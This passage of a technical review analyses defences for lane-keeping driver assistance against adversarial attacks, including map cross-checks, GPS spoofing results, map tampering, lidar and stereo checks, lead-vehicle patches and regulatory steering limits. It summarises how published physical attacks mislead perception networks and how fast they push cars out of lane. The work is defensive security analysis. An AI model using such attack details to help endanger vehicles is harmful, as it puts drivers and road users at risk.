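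In a final test, the team drove 2 km of highway at about 120 km/h with LaneGuard running on a laptop. It raised no false alarms. To simulate an attack, they added the average offset from the earlier patch attacks to the live lane detections, and LaneGuard missed only four separate frames. This shows that the software can keep up with the camera. But the drive lasted only a minute, so the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 180 an hour at 95% confidence. The average attack was also easy to detect, because its area was well above the threshold.

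### A false bend that stays under the threshold

Sato and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could keep the area below the threshold by moving the car gradually. They expect this to take longer, giving the driver time to take over, but leave the question for future work. The estimates below are based on LaneGuard's formula but are not theirs.

If the road is straight and the attack produces a bend of constant curvature k, the detected lane is ½kx² to the side at distance x. The area is then

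δ = ∫₀²⁰ ½kx² dx = k · 20³ / 6 ≈ 1,333·k

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a bend that requires a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² has a curvature of 3 / 20² = 0.0075 per metre, or a radius of 133 m. Its area is 10 m², about a third of the average area in normal driving. Lowering the threshold to that average would flag a large share of normal frames and still miss this bend.

If the steering builds up as quickly as in the dirty road patch attack and then holds at 3 m/s², the car touches the line of a highway lane after about 0.93 seconds. By then it is pointing about 6° away from the road's direction, which adds about 21 m² and brings the total to 31 m², still not enough for LaneGuard to raise an alarm.

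The threshold would have to be about 0.8 m², less than a hundredth of its actual value, to make an attack take longer than the driver's 2.5-second reaction time. An area of 0.8 m² corresponds to an average gap of 4 cm between the route and the detected lane.

By the same formula, the area of 89.8 m² at which LaneGuard flags a lane corresponds to a bend with a radius of about 15 m. Following such a bend at 72 km/h would require a sideways acceleration of 27 m/s², far beyond what tyres can provide. Even at 45 km/h it would require more than 10 m/s². A simple curvature limit would reject the bend without a map.

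The false bends in the detected attacks may not have been so sharp at first. LaneGuard draws the route relative to the car's heading, so a car that has already turned 20° away from the road adds about 70 m² by itself. Sato and colleagues do not report how far the car had moved when the alarm came, so some of the detections may have been too late to help.

A map check could work much better with more accurate data. At a distance of 20 m, the 133 m bend is 1.5 m away from the true lane. The map contains enough information to detect this difference, but LaneGuard misses it because of errors in heading and map matching. A gyroscope could provide a steadier heading than two successive GPS positions, and Sato and colleagues mention motion sensors as a possible improvement.

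### False positions

An attacker who cannot change the map can try to make the car miscalculate its position on it. GPS spoofing does this by transmitting false satellite signals stronger than the real ones. Self-driving cars were thought to be fairly safe from spoofing because they combine GPS with lidar and motion sensors, which should outweigh a false GPS signal.

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested this assumption on Baidu's positioning software. It usually held. In 71% of cases, even the strongest spoofing they could find shifted the estimated position by less than half a metre, and a shift of about 0.9 m is needed to drive a car off the road. But when noise made the positioning filter uncertain, it gave GPS more weight and its estimate moved towards the false position. The correct lidar position then differed so much from the estimate that the filter rejected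 it as an error. A lane-tracking filter can fail in the same way after accepting a false lane.

In FusionRipper, the attack by Shen and colleagues, the attacker follows the victim in another vehicle and waits for such a moment. When the attack could last up to two minutes, at least 97% of attempts to force the victim off the road succeeded on each of six recorded drives, in less than 35 seconds on average. These results came from the best attack settings for each drive. With settings chosen in advance from other drives, the average success rate was 84.2%. Shen and colleagues added the false positions to recorded and simulated data and did not transmit signals to a moving car.

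*The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) found that acceleration and high-speed cruising also make the filter more vulnerable to false GPS data. In a comparison that allowed for large spoofing errors, attacks timed to these periods succeeded in 82% of off-road attempts, compared with 59.5% for FusionRipper. They took an average of 16.6 seconds, down from 20.2, and did not require the attacker to follow the car.

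Drivers use lane keeping most when cruising at high speed, so the finding is a concern for any map check. However, the evidence for high speeds comes from simulation. The test vehicle could not exceed 4.5 m/s, and legal restrictions prevented Zhang and colleagues from transmitting false GPS signals. Neither team tested Super Cruise. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents a practical attack on positioning systems that rely on lidar, so lidar does not remove the problem either.

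Spoofing satellite positioning is most dangerous when the car steers by its position on the map. If the car uses the map only to check the lane its camera detects, spoofing alone cannot steer the car, but it can cause false alarms.

Using spoofing to hide a road patch would be harder. The camera still detects the true lane before the car reaches the patch, so a false position would already cause a mismatch. A sideways position error also does not look like a bend in the lane. The attacker would therefore have to change the car's apparent position and heading in step with the false lane, within about a second. There appears to be no published test of such a combined attack.

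A detector like LaneGuard is more exposed to false GPS signals because it relies on a single receiver. Such a signal could make the car appear to be at a point where the mapped road bends, so the false lane would match the route.

The camera can also help protect the positioning system. After the FusionRipper study, the researchers contacted 29 companies, 17 of which began investigating. As an immediate measure, the researchers recommended detecting GPS spoofing and checking the car's position against camera-based lane detection, according to Synced (2021). LD3 also uses detected lanes to check position. Comparing the camera with the positioning system can reveal an attack on either one, provided the attacker does not control both.

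### Roadworks, old maps and altered maps

A map check can flag roadworks as an attack. New lines lead the car out of its mapped lane, and the car should follow them. Every car with the same map will raise a false alarm there until the map is updated.

Miyu Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, report typical update intervals for each layer of an HD map. Lane markings belong to the geometric layer, which providers update every few days to weeks. The base layer, which holds the road's basic shape, can remain unchanged for weeks to months. A lane closure that lasts one night may therefore never appear in the map's lane markings. Real-time closure data can help, but only if someone reports the closure and the car receives the report.

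Attackers may also be able to change the map. Anyone can edit OpenStreetMap, one of the two maps used with LaneGuard. Commercial maps have fewer editors, but a compromised supplier or update server could send false data to many cars at once.

In a simulation of the self-driving software Autoware, Miyu Sato and colleagues edited the stored map to widen a 3 m lane at an intersection. When the mapped lane was more than 4 m wide, the planned path shifted by more than half a metre. The car also followed a false centre line they added to the map. Autoware steers by the map, so these changes would have less effect on a car that uses the map only as a check.

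Crowd-sourced maps create a more direct problem, because an attack on the road can also add the false lane to the map, which would then match what the car detects. Some providers update their maps with sensor data from passing cars, and Miyu Sato and colleagues warn that painted lines or patches on the road could enter the map this way. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* raises the same concern about maps that cars build from their own sensors and then share.

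Requiring reports from several cars offers little protection if the cars all run the same lane detection model, because the same patch may mislead them all. Digital signatures, which Miyu Sato and colleagues recommend, prevent outsiders from changing a map update, but a provider could still sign a map that contains false observations. Surveying the road with a different sensor would help more. GM's mapping vehicles use lidar, which a patch designed for a camera model is unlikely to fool, although real paint could still mislead it.

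### Which source should win a disagreement

Self-driving systems such as Apollo and Autoware take lane lines from a stored map instead of detecting them while driving, as Sato and colleagues note in the LaneGuard paper. A sticker on the road therefore has no direct effect on how these systems steer, but a false position can cause the car to drive off the road. These systems also need another source of information about roadworks.

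A map provides no protection if the system always follows the camera when the two disagree. Always following the map would be worse for most lane-keeping systems, because their positioning is less accurate than a self-driving car's and because roadworks, which can make the map out of date, are far more common than attacks.

The shape of the mismatch between the map and the camera can help the software identify the cause. If they differ by the same amount at every distance, the position estimate is probably wrong, and the car can keep following the camera. A difference that grows in proportion to distance suggests a heading error, which a gyroscope can help confirm. If the two agree near the car but separate rapidly ahead, the cause is more likely to be a false bend, roadworks or an outdated map. The software cannot distinguish between these three by shape alone, and an attacker could also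 design a false lane that looks like a heading error.

A reasonable compromise is to use the map to flag a suspect lane without immediately steering by the map instead. The car could then respond as it would to any other alarm, by holding the last path on which the map and the camera agreed. GM similarly requires maps and sensors to agree for hands-free driving.

Unlike most of the other checks, an HD map with accurate positioning can also give the car a lane to follow after an alarm, for the few seconds the driver needs to take over. LaneGuard cannot do this because its route usually shows only the centre of the road. The mapped lane may lead into a closed section at roadworks, so the car should follow it only briefly and while its other sensors show that the way ahead is clear.

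## Lidar, radar, additional cameras and the vehicle ahead

A car can also check its lane camera against its other sensors, which avoid the problem of outdated maps because they measure the road as it is now. The check works only if the two sources are independent, in the sense that no single physical object can mislead both in the same direction. If a sticker makes the camera detect a lane that bends left and prevents the other sensor from detecting any lane, the car has lost its backup, but software can still notice the mismatch.

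Whether sensors fail independently depends as much on the object they detect as on the sensors themselves. For example, a shadow misleads a camera but not lidar, while a line of real road paint can mislead both.

### Finding lane paint with a laser

Road paint contains glass beads, so it reflects a lidar's laser pulses more strongly than asphalt does. Certad, Morales-Alvarez and Olaverri-Monreal (2022), in *Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information*, use this difference to find lane lines with a 64-layer lidar, in which each layer scans the surroundings at its own vertical angle:

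1. The software keeps the points near road level and fits a plane to them.
2. It removes kerbs and pavements by grouping neighbouring points whose surfaces tilt by less than 2° relative to each other.
3. For each layer, it chooses a reflectivity threshold that separates road from paint.
4. It fits straight lines to the points above the threshold and discards points that support no line.

The third step chooses the threshold t that maximizes

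σ²(t) = ω_R · ω_M · (μ_R − μ_M)²

where ω_R and ω_M are the shares of points below and above t, and μ_R and μ_M are their average reflectivities.

In tests on a track and two highways, 97% of the points the software accepted lay on lane markings, and it found 94% of all marking points. Low sun directly ahead made almost no difference. At highway speed, however, the points on dashed lines were sometimes too sparse to support a line. The lidar also could not detect the road at all under a layer of water.

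Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Pandar128 dataset for lane line detection*, used a 128-beam lidar and a neural network that marks lane paint on a top-down grid of 5 cm cells. They report detecting lines reliably up to 40 m ahead, the limit of their test area, and up to 25 m in bad weather. The F1 score was between 0.84 and 0.93 on five test drives but only 0.59 on a sixth, counting a point as correct if it lay within 0.2 m of the true line. *K-Lane* (2021), an earlier lidar benchmark, reports an F1 score of 82.1% with a different scoring method.

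A lidar range of 40 m is short but enough to expose the gradual 600 m bend that passed every geometric check. Once a car at 120 km/h has followed this bend for 0.6 seconds, the false lane 40 m ahead is half a metre from the true one, while the car has drifted only 2 cm sideways. With a range of 25 m, the same gap takes about a second to appear, and the car has drifted 10 cm. Either range leaves time to correct the steering, provided the lidar has found the true lines.

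### How patches and stickers look to lidar

A dirty road patch probably would not create a false lane in lidar data, because its stains are designed to fool a camera and its lane-detection network, and the visible brightness of ink does not reliably predict how it reflects an infrared laser.

The patch may still hide the lane from the lidar. The attacker redraws any real lines the patch covers, but redrawn lines without glass beads may reflect too weakly to pass the threshold. The lidar could then lose both lines for up to 36 m, nearly its whole range. Worn paint and standing water cause similar gaps, so software cannot treat every gap as an attack.

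False markings are harder to expose. Reflective tape and paint with glass beads look like lane lines to a lidar, in the same place as in the camera image. Plain white paint is a borderline case because it lacks the beads but may still reflect more than asphalt. A lidar might miss the one-centimetre strip that Jing and colleagues used, which would fill only a fifth of a 5 cm grid cell. Stripes of sunlight should not mislead a lidar, because it supplies its own light. These predictions are based on how the sensor works, and none of the lidar studies above tested patches or stickers.

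The software that reads the lidar data can also make the lidar less independent of the camera. *Super LiDAR Intensity for Robotic Perception* (2025) turns lidar readings into dense, photograph-like images and finds lanes in them with LaneATT, a camera model. In Sato and Chen's tests, drawn lines misled LaneATT more often than any other model. If both sensors use the same network design, they could share a weakness to straight painted lines.

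Cost has been the main objection to lidar. In the 2021 version of their paper, Sato and colleagues put the price at $4,000 or more per unit and noted that production Level 2 systems generally did not use it. They quoted Elon Musk calling lidars "expensive sensors that are unnecessary". Certad and colleagues reported falling prices and wider use a year later, so $4,000 is a poor guide to the cost in 2026. Even a much lower price matters when the sensor would have to go into every car that needs protection, and Beránek and colleagues note that European Union law has required lane-keeping assistance in all new cars since July 2024.

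### Kerbs, barriers and road edges

Lidar can also locate the edges of the road without relying on paint. A kerb differs from the road in height and tilt, and a barrier stands out even more clearly. Certad and colleagues describe an earlier method that removes the road surface from the data, groups the remaining objects by sideways position and fits curves to them. Radar can also detect metal barriers, though less precisely, and flat paint hardly affects it.

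An attack that lies flat on the road, such as a patch, a sticker or a stripe of sunlight, can mislead the camera without affecting these cues, because it doesn't change the position of a kerb. To mislead both the camera and these cues, an attacker would have to put up something solid, which is more conspicuous and harder to disguise as dirt.

Road edges show where the road ends, but not where the lane is within it. If a 3 m hard shoulder separates the lane from a barrier, a false lane can shift by 3 m before it reaches the barrier, four times the shift needed to take a car out of a highway lane. A better check is to compare the shapes of the lane and the barrier. The two usually run parallel, so a lane that bends beside a straight barrier is suspicious. For the bend described earlier, with a radius of 133 m, the gap between lane and barrier would change by 1.5 m within 20 m. This comparison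 can still be made where a patch hides the lane lines from the lidar.

The comparison fails at exits and merges, where the road edge diverges from the lane, and on roads with no kerb or barrier. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, other vehicles may hide both road edges.

### More cameras on the same road

Side and rear cameras are cheaper than lidar, and many cars already have them for parking. They view the same surface as the front camera, but from different angles. A front camera 1.2 m above the road views a patch 20 m ahead at about 3° to the surface, so the stains on it look very short. A side camera 1 m above the road views the asphalt 1.5 m away at about 34°, so the stains have a quite different shape. A pattern optimized only for the front view therefore may not affect the side camera.

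An additional camera needs a very different view of the road to help, because a dirty road patch already has to work from every position along the approach. A second forward-facing camera half a metre away would probably give little protection. An adaptive attacker could also optimize one pattern for all the cameras, although this is harder when different networks process the images.

Until the car has driven over the start of the patch, a rear camera films clean road, so it can show that the car is turning away from the true lane. Side cameras can show the car approaching a line. Both kinds of camera measure drift that has already begun, so, like an alarm based on the car's position, they are better suited to gentle attacks than to fast ones.

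Additional cameras cannot expose a false marking that looks real, whatever their angle. Every correctly calibrated camera locates the paint at the same place on the road, but this proves only that the line exists.

### How a stereo pair can add a weakness

A second camera can also introduce new errors. A stereo pair estimates distance Z from the shift d, in pixels, between an object's positions in the two images:

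Z = f·B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. To measure d, software looks for the shift at which the two images match best. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeating patterns can confuse this search. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, a shift of d + s matches about as well as d. If f is 700 pixels and B is 12 cm (illustrative figures), an object 10 m away has a shift of 8.4 pixels. A 3-pixel error in either direction would place it at 7.4 or 15.6 m.

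In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues used simple repeating patterns to make a commercial stereo camera, the ZED2, overestimate the distance to obstacles by up to 20 m or underestimate it by up to 12 m. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a self-driving framework. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the pattern as a checkerboard-like projection on the back of a vehicle. Simple repetition does not always work, however. In one *DepthVanish* test with a repeating patch, the estimated distance was 7.1 m and the true distance was 7 m. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness they found to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated.

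*DoubleStar* (2021) attacked a stereo camera by shining strong lights at it, so that its software matched two different bright spots to each other and reported an obstacle that was not there.

All three studies concern obstacles rather than lane lines, but the problem also affects road edges. A car without lidar might use stereo depth to locate a fence or guard rail, and evenly spaced posts form a repeating pattern. The University of Florida article lists stripes on a fence among the natural causes of wrong distances. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose using the similarity scores from the matching step to detect and suppress such errors. Without such a safeguard, adding stereo to check lanes could cause unnecessary braking on ordinary roads.

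### Following the vehicle ahead

The vehicle ahead has already driven over the road in the camera's view. If it went straight where the camera detects a bend, the bend may be false. With a gap of two seconds at 72 km/h, that vehicle is 40 m ahead. A false bend with a radius of 133 m would put the lane 6 m to the side at that distance, so even a rough radar or camera measurement of the vehicle's position would reveal the mismatch. A gentle false bend is harder to detect this way because the smaller shift can resemble a driver's normal wandering within the lane.

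A car under attack often has no vehicle close ahead whose path it could use as a cue. The dirty road patch attack assumes free-flowing traffic, which Sato and colleagues define as a gap of at least 5 to 9 seconds to the vehicle ahead, or 100 to 180 m at 72 km/h. In denser traffic, the path of the vehicle ahead is easier to measure, but that vehicle also hides much of the patch.

The path of the vehicle ahead is misleading when that vehicle changes lanes or takes an exit, so software should never steer by that path alone. Several vehicles driving straight on are stronger evidence than one. Even then, a vehicle with the same lane detection model may follow the same patch or false marking, and its path would appear to confirm the false lane.

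Attackers can also put a patch on the back of the vehicle ahead. Cao, Guo and colleagues showed in a simulator that this could steer openpilot out of its lane. Such a patch moves with the traffic, so it can stay in view far longer than a 36 m patch on the road. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* describes similar patches that distort the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead when it is within about 80 m. Adaptive cruise control relies on that estimate, so these patches can affect speed.

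*Beyond Crash* (2026) takes the idea further with a lead vehicle that displays changing patches on its rear. A camera monitors how the following car responds, and software uses that response to select the next patch. The aim is to guide the car to the attacker's chosen destination while it continues to obey traffic rules. Such an attack would be hard to detect by looking only for unsafe driving, but comparing the car's path with its planned route might reveal it.

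The vehicle ahead provides no independent check on the camera if the attacker controls it. The attacker can display a pattern on the vehicle that makes the camera detect a lane bending to the right, then drift to the right, so that both sources are wrong in the same direction. Radar would measure the vehicle's path correctly, but the path would be part of the attack. However, the attacker has to stay in front of the victim in traffic, which is much riskier than leaving a sticker on the road.

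### Attacks on lane maps built while driving

Some driving systems use online map construction, in which a neural network builds a lane map from live sensor data. The network combines images from cameras all around the car into a top-down map of road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, each represented by a chain of points. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, by Lou, Hu and colleagues, presents what they believe to be the first physical attacks on these networks.

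The attacks exploit a network's tendency to draw both sides of the road alike. Lou and colleagues selected 100 scenes, mostly forks and merges, in which one road boundary turned away while the other stayed fairly straight. Even without an attack, the MapTR network drew the boundaries as symmetric in about a third of the scenes. The attacker makes this error more likely by disturbing the camera's view of where the boundaries separate, using either a 3,000-lumen flashlight or a printed board beside the road. One version of the attack hides a turning, and the other makes the road appear to turn too early.

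Lou and colleagues first added light from the flashlight or a 3 by 2 m board to recorded images, then gave the maps MapTR produced from them to a path planner. Without an attack, the planner failed to reach at least one of its goals in 27% of scenes. Hiding the turning with either the light or the board raised this to 44%. The planned path crossed the true road boundary in 10% of scenes without an attack. The early-turn attack raised this to 27% with the flashlight and 21% with the board, although other tables in the study give 26% and 17%.

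They then tested both devices, the flashlight and a board 1 m square, at eight places on closed roads, using a car with six cameras. MapTR wrongly mapped the road as straight at one place without an attack, at all eight with the flashlight and at seven with the board. The early-turn attack worked at three places with the flashlight and two with the board. The team recorded images at chosen positions and did not let the car steer by the false maps. Because of this, and because the attack weakens once the car has passed the device, the results show errors in the map but not how far a car would leave its lane.

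The threat to lane keeping is greatest at exits and merges. A board designed to reverse the road's apparent symmetry lowered MapTR's accuracy on road boundaries from 48.9% to 39.2% in asymmetric scenes, but only from 60.4% to 59.1% in symmetric ones. This attack is therefore much less effective on an ordinary stretch of motorway.

Another network, GeMap, has a camera-only version and one that adds lidar. Neither the flashlight nor the board affected the lidar data.

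| Result | Sensors | No attack | Flashlight | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with an unreachable goal | Cameras | 19% | 36% | 39% |
| Scenes with an unreachable goal | Cameras and lidar | 15% | 27% | 26% |
| Scenes with a path across the road boundary | Cameras | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| Scenes with a path across the road boundary | Cameras and lidar | 10% | 18% | 16% |

Lidar reduced the increase caused by the attacks by 29 to 50%, but the network still relied partly on the attacked cameras. With 100 scenes, small differences in the table mean little, but lidar reduced the increase in all four comparisons.

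As a defense, Lou and colleagues trained MapTR further on 2,471 asymmetric scenes, because such scenes made up only about a fifth of its original training data. The share of scenes with an unreachable goal fell from 44% to 33% under the flashlight attack, but only to 41% under the board attack. For early turns, the share with unsafe paths fell from 26% to 21% with the flashlight and rose from 17% to 18% with the board. More varied training data is worthwhile, but most of the problem remains. Lou and colleagues also blame the network's design, because it lets one boundary influence how the other is drawn and uses flexible chains of points that can take almost any shape.

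They also measured MapTR's uncertainty with random dropout, as Jiao and colleagues did for lane lines. Uncertainty was lower when MapTR wrongly drew an asymmetric road as symmetric (0.178) than when it drew a road as asymmetric (0.464). A planner that became cautious only when uncertainty was high would therefore tend to rely on the incorrect maps.

### Fused networks and separate comparisons

The lidar version of GeMap uses learned fusion, in which a single network combines camera and lidar data to produce one map. The two sensors nearly always show the same road during training, so the network probably learns little about handling disagreements between them. Lou and colleagues explain the attacks' success by noting that cameras also provide much of the detail that identifies map elements. Developers could train the network on scenes with deliberately corrupted images, but the protection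 would again depend on which corruptions they included.

Fusion can hide a disagreement between sensors. Suppose an attack shifts the camera's line by 1 m, the lidar's line is correct, and fusion averages the two with a 70% weight on the camera. The fused line is 0.7 m off, and nothing in the result indicates an error. Software that compares the two lines before combining them finds a residual of 1 m, five times the 0.2 m tolerance Beránek and colleagues use. A real network does not take a simple average, but it can also lose the disagreement.

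A separate comparison therefore needs two complete outputs from networks that share no layers. The car has to run both networks, and every missing or misplaced lidar line can cause a false alarm. On the drive where Beránek and colleagues' F1 score was 0.59, the two outputs would often have disagreed even without an attack.

With LD3, the positioning defense described earlier, the car steers by its estimated position and uses the detected lane only as a check, so a lane attack cannot move the car before an alarm. After an alarm, LD3 combines both sources while the car stops. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* tested this stage with the average lane error from 40 dirty road patch recordings, and the car did not straddle a lane line in any run. However, the patches had not been optimized against LD3, and most lane-keeping cars do not have positioning accurate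 enough to steer by.

With three sources, the software can also limit the damage when they disagree by taking the median of their estimates of the lane's position. One corrupted estimate then cannot push the result outside the range of the other two. A patch that misleads only the camera would have little effect, provided the lidar finds the lines and a barrier gives a usable third estimate. However, a false line of reflective paint could mislead both the camera and the lidar, and the median would then follow the false line. Lou and colleagues also point to objects whose texture and shape disturb camera images and lidar data at the same time. If the barrier contradicts both the camera and the lidar, the software should therefore treat this as a reason for caution rather than discard the barrier estimate.

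## Steering and lateral acceleration limits

A steering limit caps how sharply the car can respond to any detected lane, so a false lane gives an attacker only limited control over steering. This holds even when the false lane is consistent with the map, the other sensors and the road's geometry, and so passes any check against them.

Engineers can limit four quantities:

- steering torque, the twisting force that the power steering motor applies;
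- steering rate, the speed at which the steering wheel turns;
- lateral acceleration, the rate at which the car's sideways speed changes, which is v²κ at speed v on a path of curvature κ;
- lateral jerk, the rate at which lateral acceleration changes.

### Limits in regulations and standards

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including lane keeping. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, covers Level 2 systems that assist with both steering and speed. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), better known as ISO 11270, is an industry standard for lane keeping on highways. For passenger cars, all three use the same two numbers:

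| Rule | Lateral acceleration | Lateral jerk, averaged over half a second | Driver override |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79 | At most 3 m/s² | At most 5 m/s³ | Needs at most 50 N of force at the wheel |
| UN Regulation 171 | Carmaker declares a value of at most 3 m/s² | At most 5 m/s³ | Possible at any time |
| ISO 11270 | At most 3 m/s² | Should be at most 5 m/s³ | Possible at any time by turning the wheel |

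Under Regulation 171, the carmaker declares a lateral acceleration up to which the system must keep the car in its lane. This value cannot exceed 3 m/s², but it is not strictly a cap on steering, whereas the jerk figure limits the system's output directly.

The table uses the 03 series of amendments to Regulation 79 and the original text of Regulation 171. The United Nations (2025) has since amended Regulation 171, and GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, lists later changes to Regulation 79. ISO has marked its standard for revision.

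Before a car goes on sale, authorities enforce the UN limits by auditing the carmaker's documents and testing the vehicle. On the road, the car's software has to apply the limits to every steering command.

openpilot does this in two places outside its neural network. According to comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a separate microcontroller called the panda passes commands to the car and restricts what openpilot can send. openpilot also steers only through messages that the carmaker designed for driver assistance, so the car's built-in limits apply as well. A road patch that misleads the camera can't loosen either set of limits. An owner can, because the code is open, but comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* threatens to ban users from its servers if they run modified versions that break its safety rules.

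### Why one bad frame moves the car 0.3 millimetres

A short calculation reproduces the 0.3 mm that Sato and colleagues give for one bad frame at 72 km/h. It starts from openpilot's limit at the time, 0.25° per 10 milliseconds or 1.25° per frame, and assumes a car with typical dimensions, a steering ratio of 14 and 2.7 m between its axles:

1. The front wheels turn by 1.25° / 14, which is 0.089° or 0.00156 radians.
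2. The car's path then has a curvature of 0.00156 / 2.7, or 0.00058 per metre.
3. At 20 m/s, the lateral acceleration is 20² × 0.00058, or 0.23 m/s².
4. Over 0.05 seconds, the car moves sideways by ½ × 0.23 × 0.05², or 0.0003 m.

This estimate assumes the full 1.25° applies from the start of the frame, but the wheel turns gradually, so the car moves only about a third as far. If the next frame is correct and the wheel returns to centre, the car still drifts sideways at about 1 cm per second, which steering in later frames can easily correct.

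A sustained error moves the car much further. With the wheel turning at its maximum rate in one direction, the car deviates by about 1 cm after five frames, 10 cm after ten and 77 cm after twenty. A pattern that causes errors in only half of the frames moves the car far less, because the car steers back at the same rate in the other half.

A fixed limit on steering rate is crude, however, because the lateral jerk it allows grows with the square of speed. For the same car, 25° per second produces a jerk of about 4.6 m/s³ at 20 m/s, just within ISO's figure, but 10.4 m/s³ at 30 m/s. comma.ai has begun to correct this. The release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9* describe new limits for Tesla cars that keep maximum lateral acceleration and jerk constant at all speeds, and announce the same change for some Toyota, Ford and Nissan models.

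### Reaching the lane line within the limits

An attacker who can sustain the error does not need to break any of these limits. Suppose a car is centred on a straight road, and a false lane makes it steer as hard as 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³ allow. On a highway, it touches the lane line after moving 0.735 m:

1. The lateral acceleration reaches its cap after 3 / 5, or 0.6 seconds.
2. By then the car has a sideways speed of ½ × 5 × 0.6², or 0.9 m/s, and has moved 5 × 0.6³ / 6, or 0.18 m.
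3. It covers the remaining 0.555 m at a constant 3 m/s². The time τ this takes satisfies 0.555 = 0.9τ + 1.5τ², so τ is 0.38 seconds.
4. The total is 0.98 seconds.

On a local road, where the car has only 0.285 m to spare, the total is 0.70 seconds.

The half-second averaging allows an even faster departure. The acceleration can jump by 2.5 m/s² instantly, as long as it then stays constant for the rest of the half-second. In that case, the car touches the highway line after 0.76 seconds. No steering motor can produce such a jump, so the real minimum lies between 0.76 and 0.98 seconds.

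comma.ai's own figure is consistent with this. *Safety* states that the ISO limits translate to 0.9 seconds of maximum steering for a deviation of 1 m. The extreme case above gives 0.88 seconds for that distance, and a steady jerk of 5 m/s³ gives 1.10. One metre is already more than the space available in a highway lane.

The dirty road patch took about 0.9 seconds on average to push a car out of its lane across highways and local roads, so it was already close to the fastest departure such limits permit. Tighter limits would slow the departure, but only much tighter ones would give a driver the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allow for a reaction.

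UNECE also requires more broadly that the system's control actions, including those caused by failures, remain controllable for the driver, taking the driver's potential reaction time into account. It lists limiting the steering output as one strategy for achieving this. If an approval authority applied this requirement to false lanes and assumed a 2.5-second reaction time, a system that only met the two numerical limits would fail.

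### How tight a fixed cap would have to be

At a constant lateral acceleration a, the car moves ½at² in time t. To keep it from touching the highway line for 2.5 seconds, a must be no more than

a = 2 × 0.735 / 2.5² ≈ 0.24 m/s²

The tightest bend a car can follow under this cap has a radius of v²/a. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), that is about 3,800 m. ISO 11270 classes any road with a radius above 5,000 m as straight, so the system could follow little more than straight roads at that speed. Motorway bends can have a radius of 510 m. Even for a gentle 1,020 m bend, the car would have to slow to 56 km/h.

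Regulation 79 would not permit such a cap either, because a carmaker has to declare a maximum lateral acceleration of at least 0.8 m/s² for speeds between 100 and 130 km/h, presumably so that the system is useful on bends. With a cap of 0.8 m/s², the car would reach the highway line in 1.4 seconds.

In 2020 the United Kingdom proposed letting lane-keeping systems exceed the cap when they could not otherwise hold the lane, for example on a tightening curve. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) describes the proposal and lists it as superseded. The proposal addressed a real danger, since a car that stops turning partway through a bend leaves its lane even without an attack.

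A stricter jerk limit does less harm to normal driving than a stricter acceleration cap. It slows the start of a turn but still lets the car build up enough acceleration for a sharp bend. To delay the lane departure by 2.5 seconds through jerk alone, the limit would have to be

j = 6 × 0.735 / 2.5³ ≈ 0.28 m/s³

This is still too strict. The gradual 600 m motorway bend described earlier requires about 0.51 m/s³ at 120 km/h. A car limited to 0.28 m/s³ would run wide and touch the outer line after about 2.7 seconds, unless it began to turn before the bend.

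A jerk limit of 0.51 m/s³ would let the car follow that bend and would increase the time before an attacked car reaches the line from 0.98 to 2.05 seconds. That is still too short for a slow driver, but it would give any defense that detects the attack more time to respond. Under the earlier timing calculation, the car would have to start steering back within 0.9 seconds instead of 0.4.

The limit would slow corrections in ordinary driving. Moving the car back by 0.3 m after a gust of wind would take about 2.7 seconds instead of 1.2. Older roads with abrupt bends would also need a higher limit, so the driver would have to steer there. These estimates assume an idealized car with no steering delay, and finding a workable limit for a real system would require road tests.

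### Limits relative to the road's true curvature

A fixed acceleration cap fails because it has to allow for the sharpest bend on which the system operates, and an attacker can use that whole allowance on a straight road. A better limit would restrict only the difference between the steering and what the road requires:

|a − v²κ_road| ≤ 0.24 m/s²

Here κ_road is the road's true curvature. On a 600 m bend at 30 m/s, following the road requires 1.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration, so the car could use between 1.26 and 1.74 m/s². On a straight road, it could use at most 0.24 m/s² in either direction. In both cases, a centred car following a false lane would take about 2.5 seconds to reach the line.

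The limit protects the vehicle only if the road curvature κ_road comes from a source other than the lane detection model, such as an HD map with accurate positioning. If the model supplied κ_road, a false bend would raise the limit along with the steering.

Small errors in the map or in the car's position on it are tolerable. Suppose the software places the car 5 m too far along a stretch of road where the required lateral acceleration rises at 0.5 m/s³. At 30 m/s, the error in required acceleration is about 0.08 m/s², a third of the allowance. The allowance also has to cover the car's normal steering corrections, so the software needs a more accurate position where the curvature changes quickly.

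A limit based on an outdated map would stop the car from following a real diversion at roadworks, so the software would have to warn the driver whenever the limit restricted the steering. During an attack, a driver who takes the full 2.5 seconds to react starts to respond just as the car touches the line, moving sideways at about 0.6 m/s. Even if the driver immediately steers back with a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², the car crosses the line by about 6 cm. A slightly smaller allowance would prevent this but leave less room for normal corrections.

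### Torque limits and the driver's ability to override

Torque limits, unlike limits on the car's motion, are meant to stop a faulty or deceived system from holding the wheel against the driver. Without them, the power steering motor could apply more torque than a driver can resist.

Regulation 79 limits the force a driver needs to override the system to 50 N at the wheel. On a wheel with a radius of 19 cm, that is a torque of 9.5 newton-metres. An early draft only required carmakers to suppress "excessive" intervention, for instance through steering torque. The carmakers' association OICA then proposed measurable thresholds (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions*, 2016).

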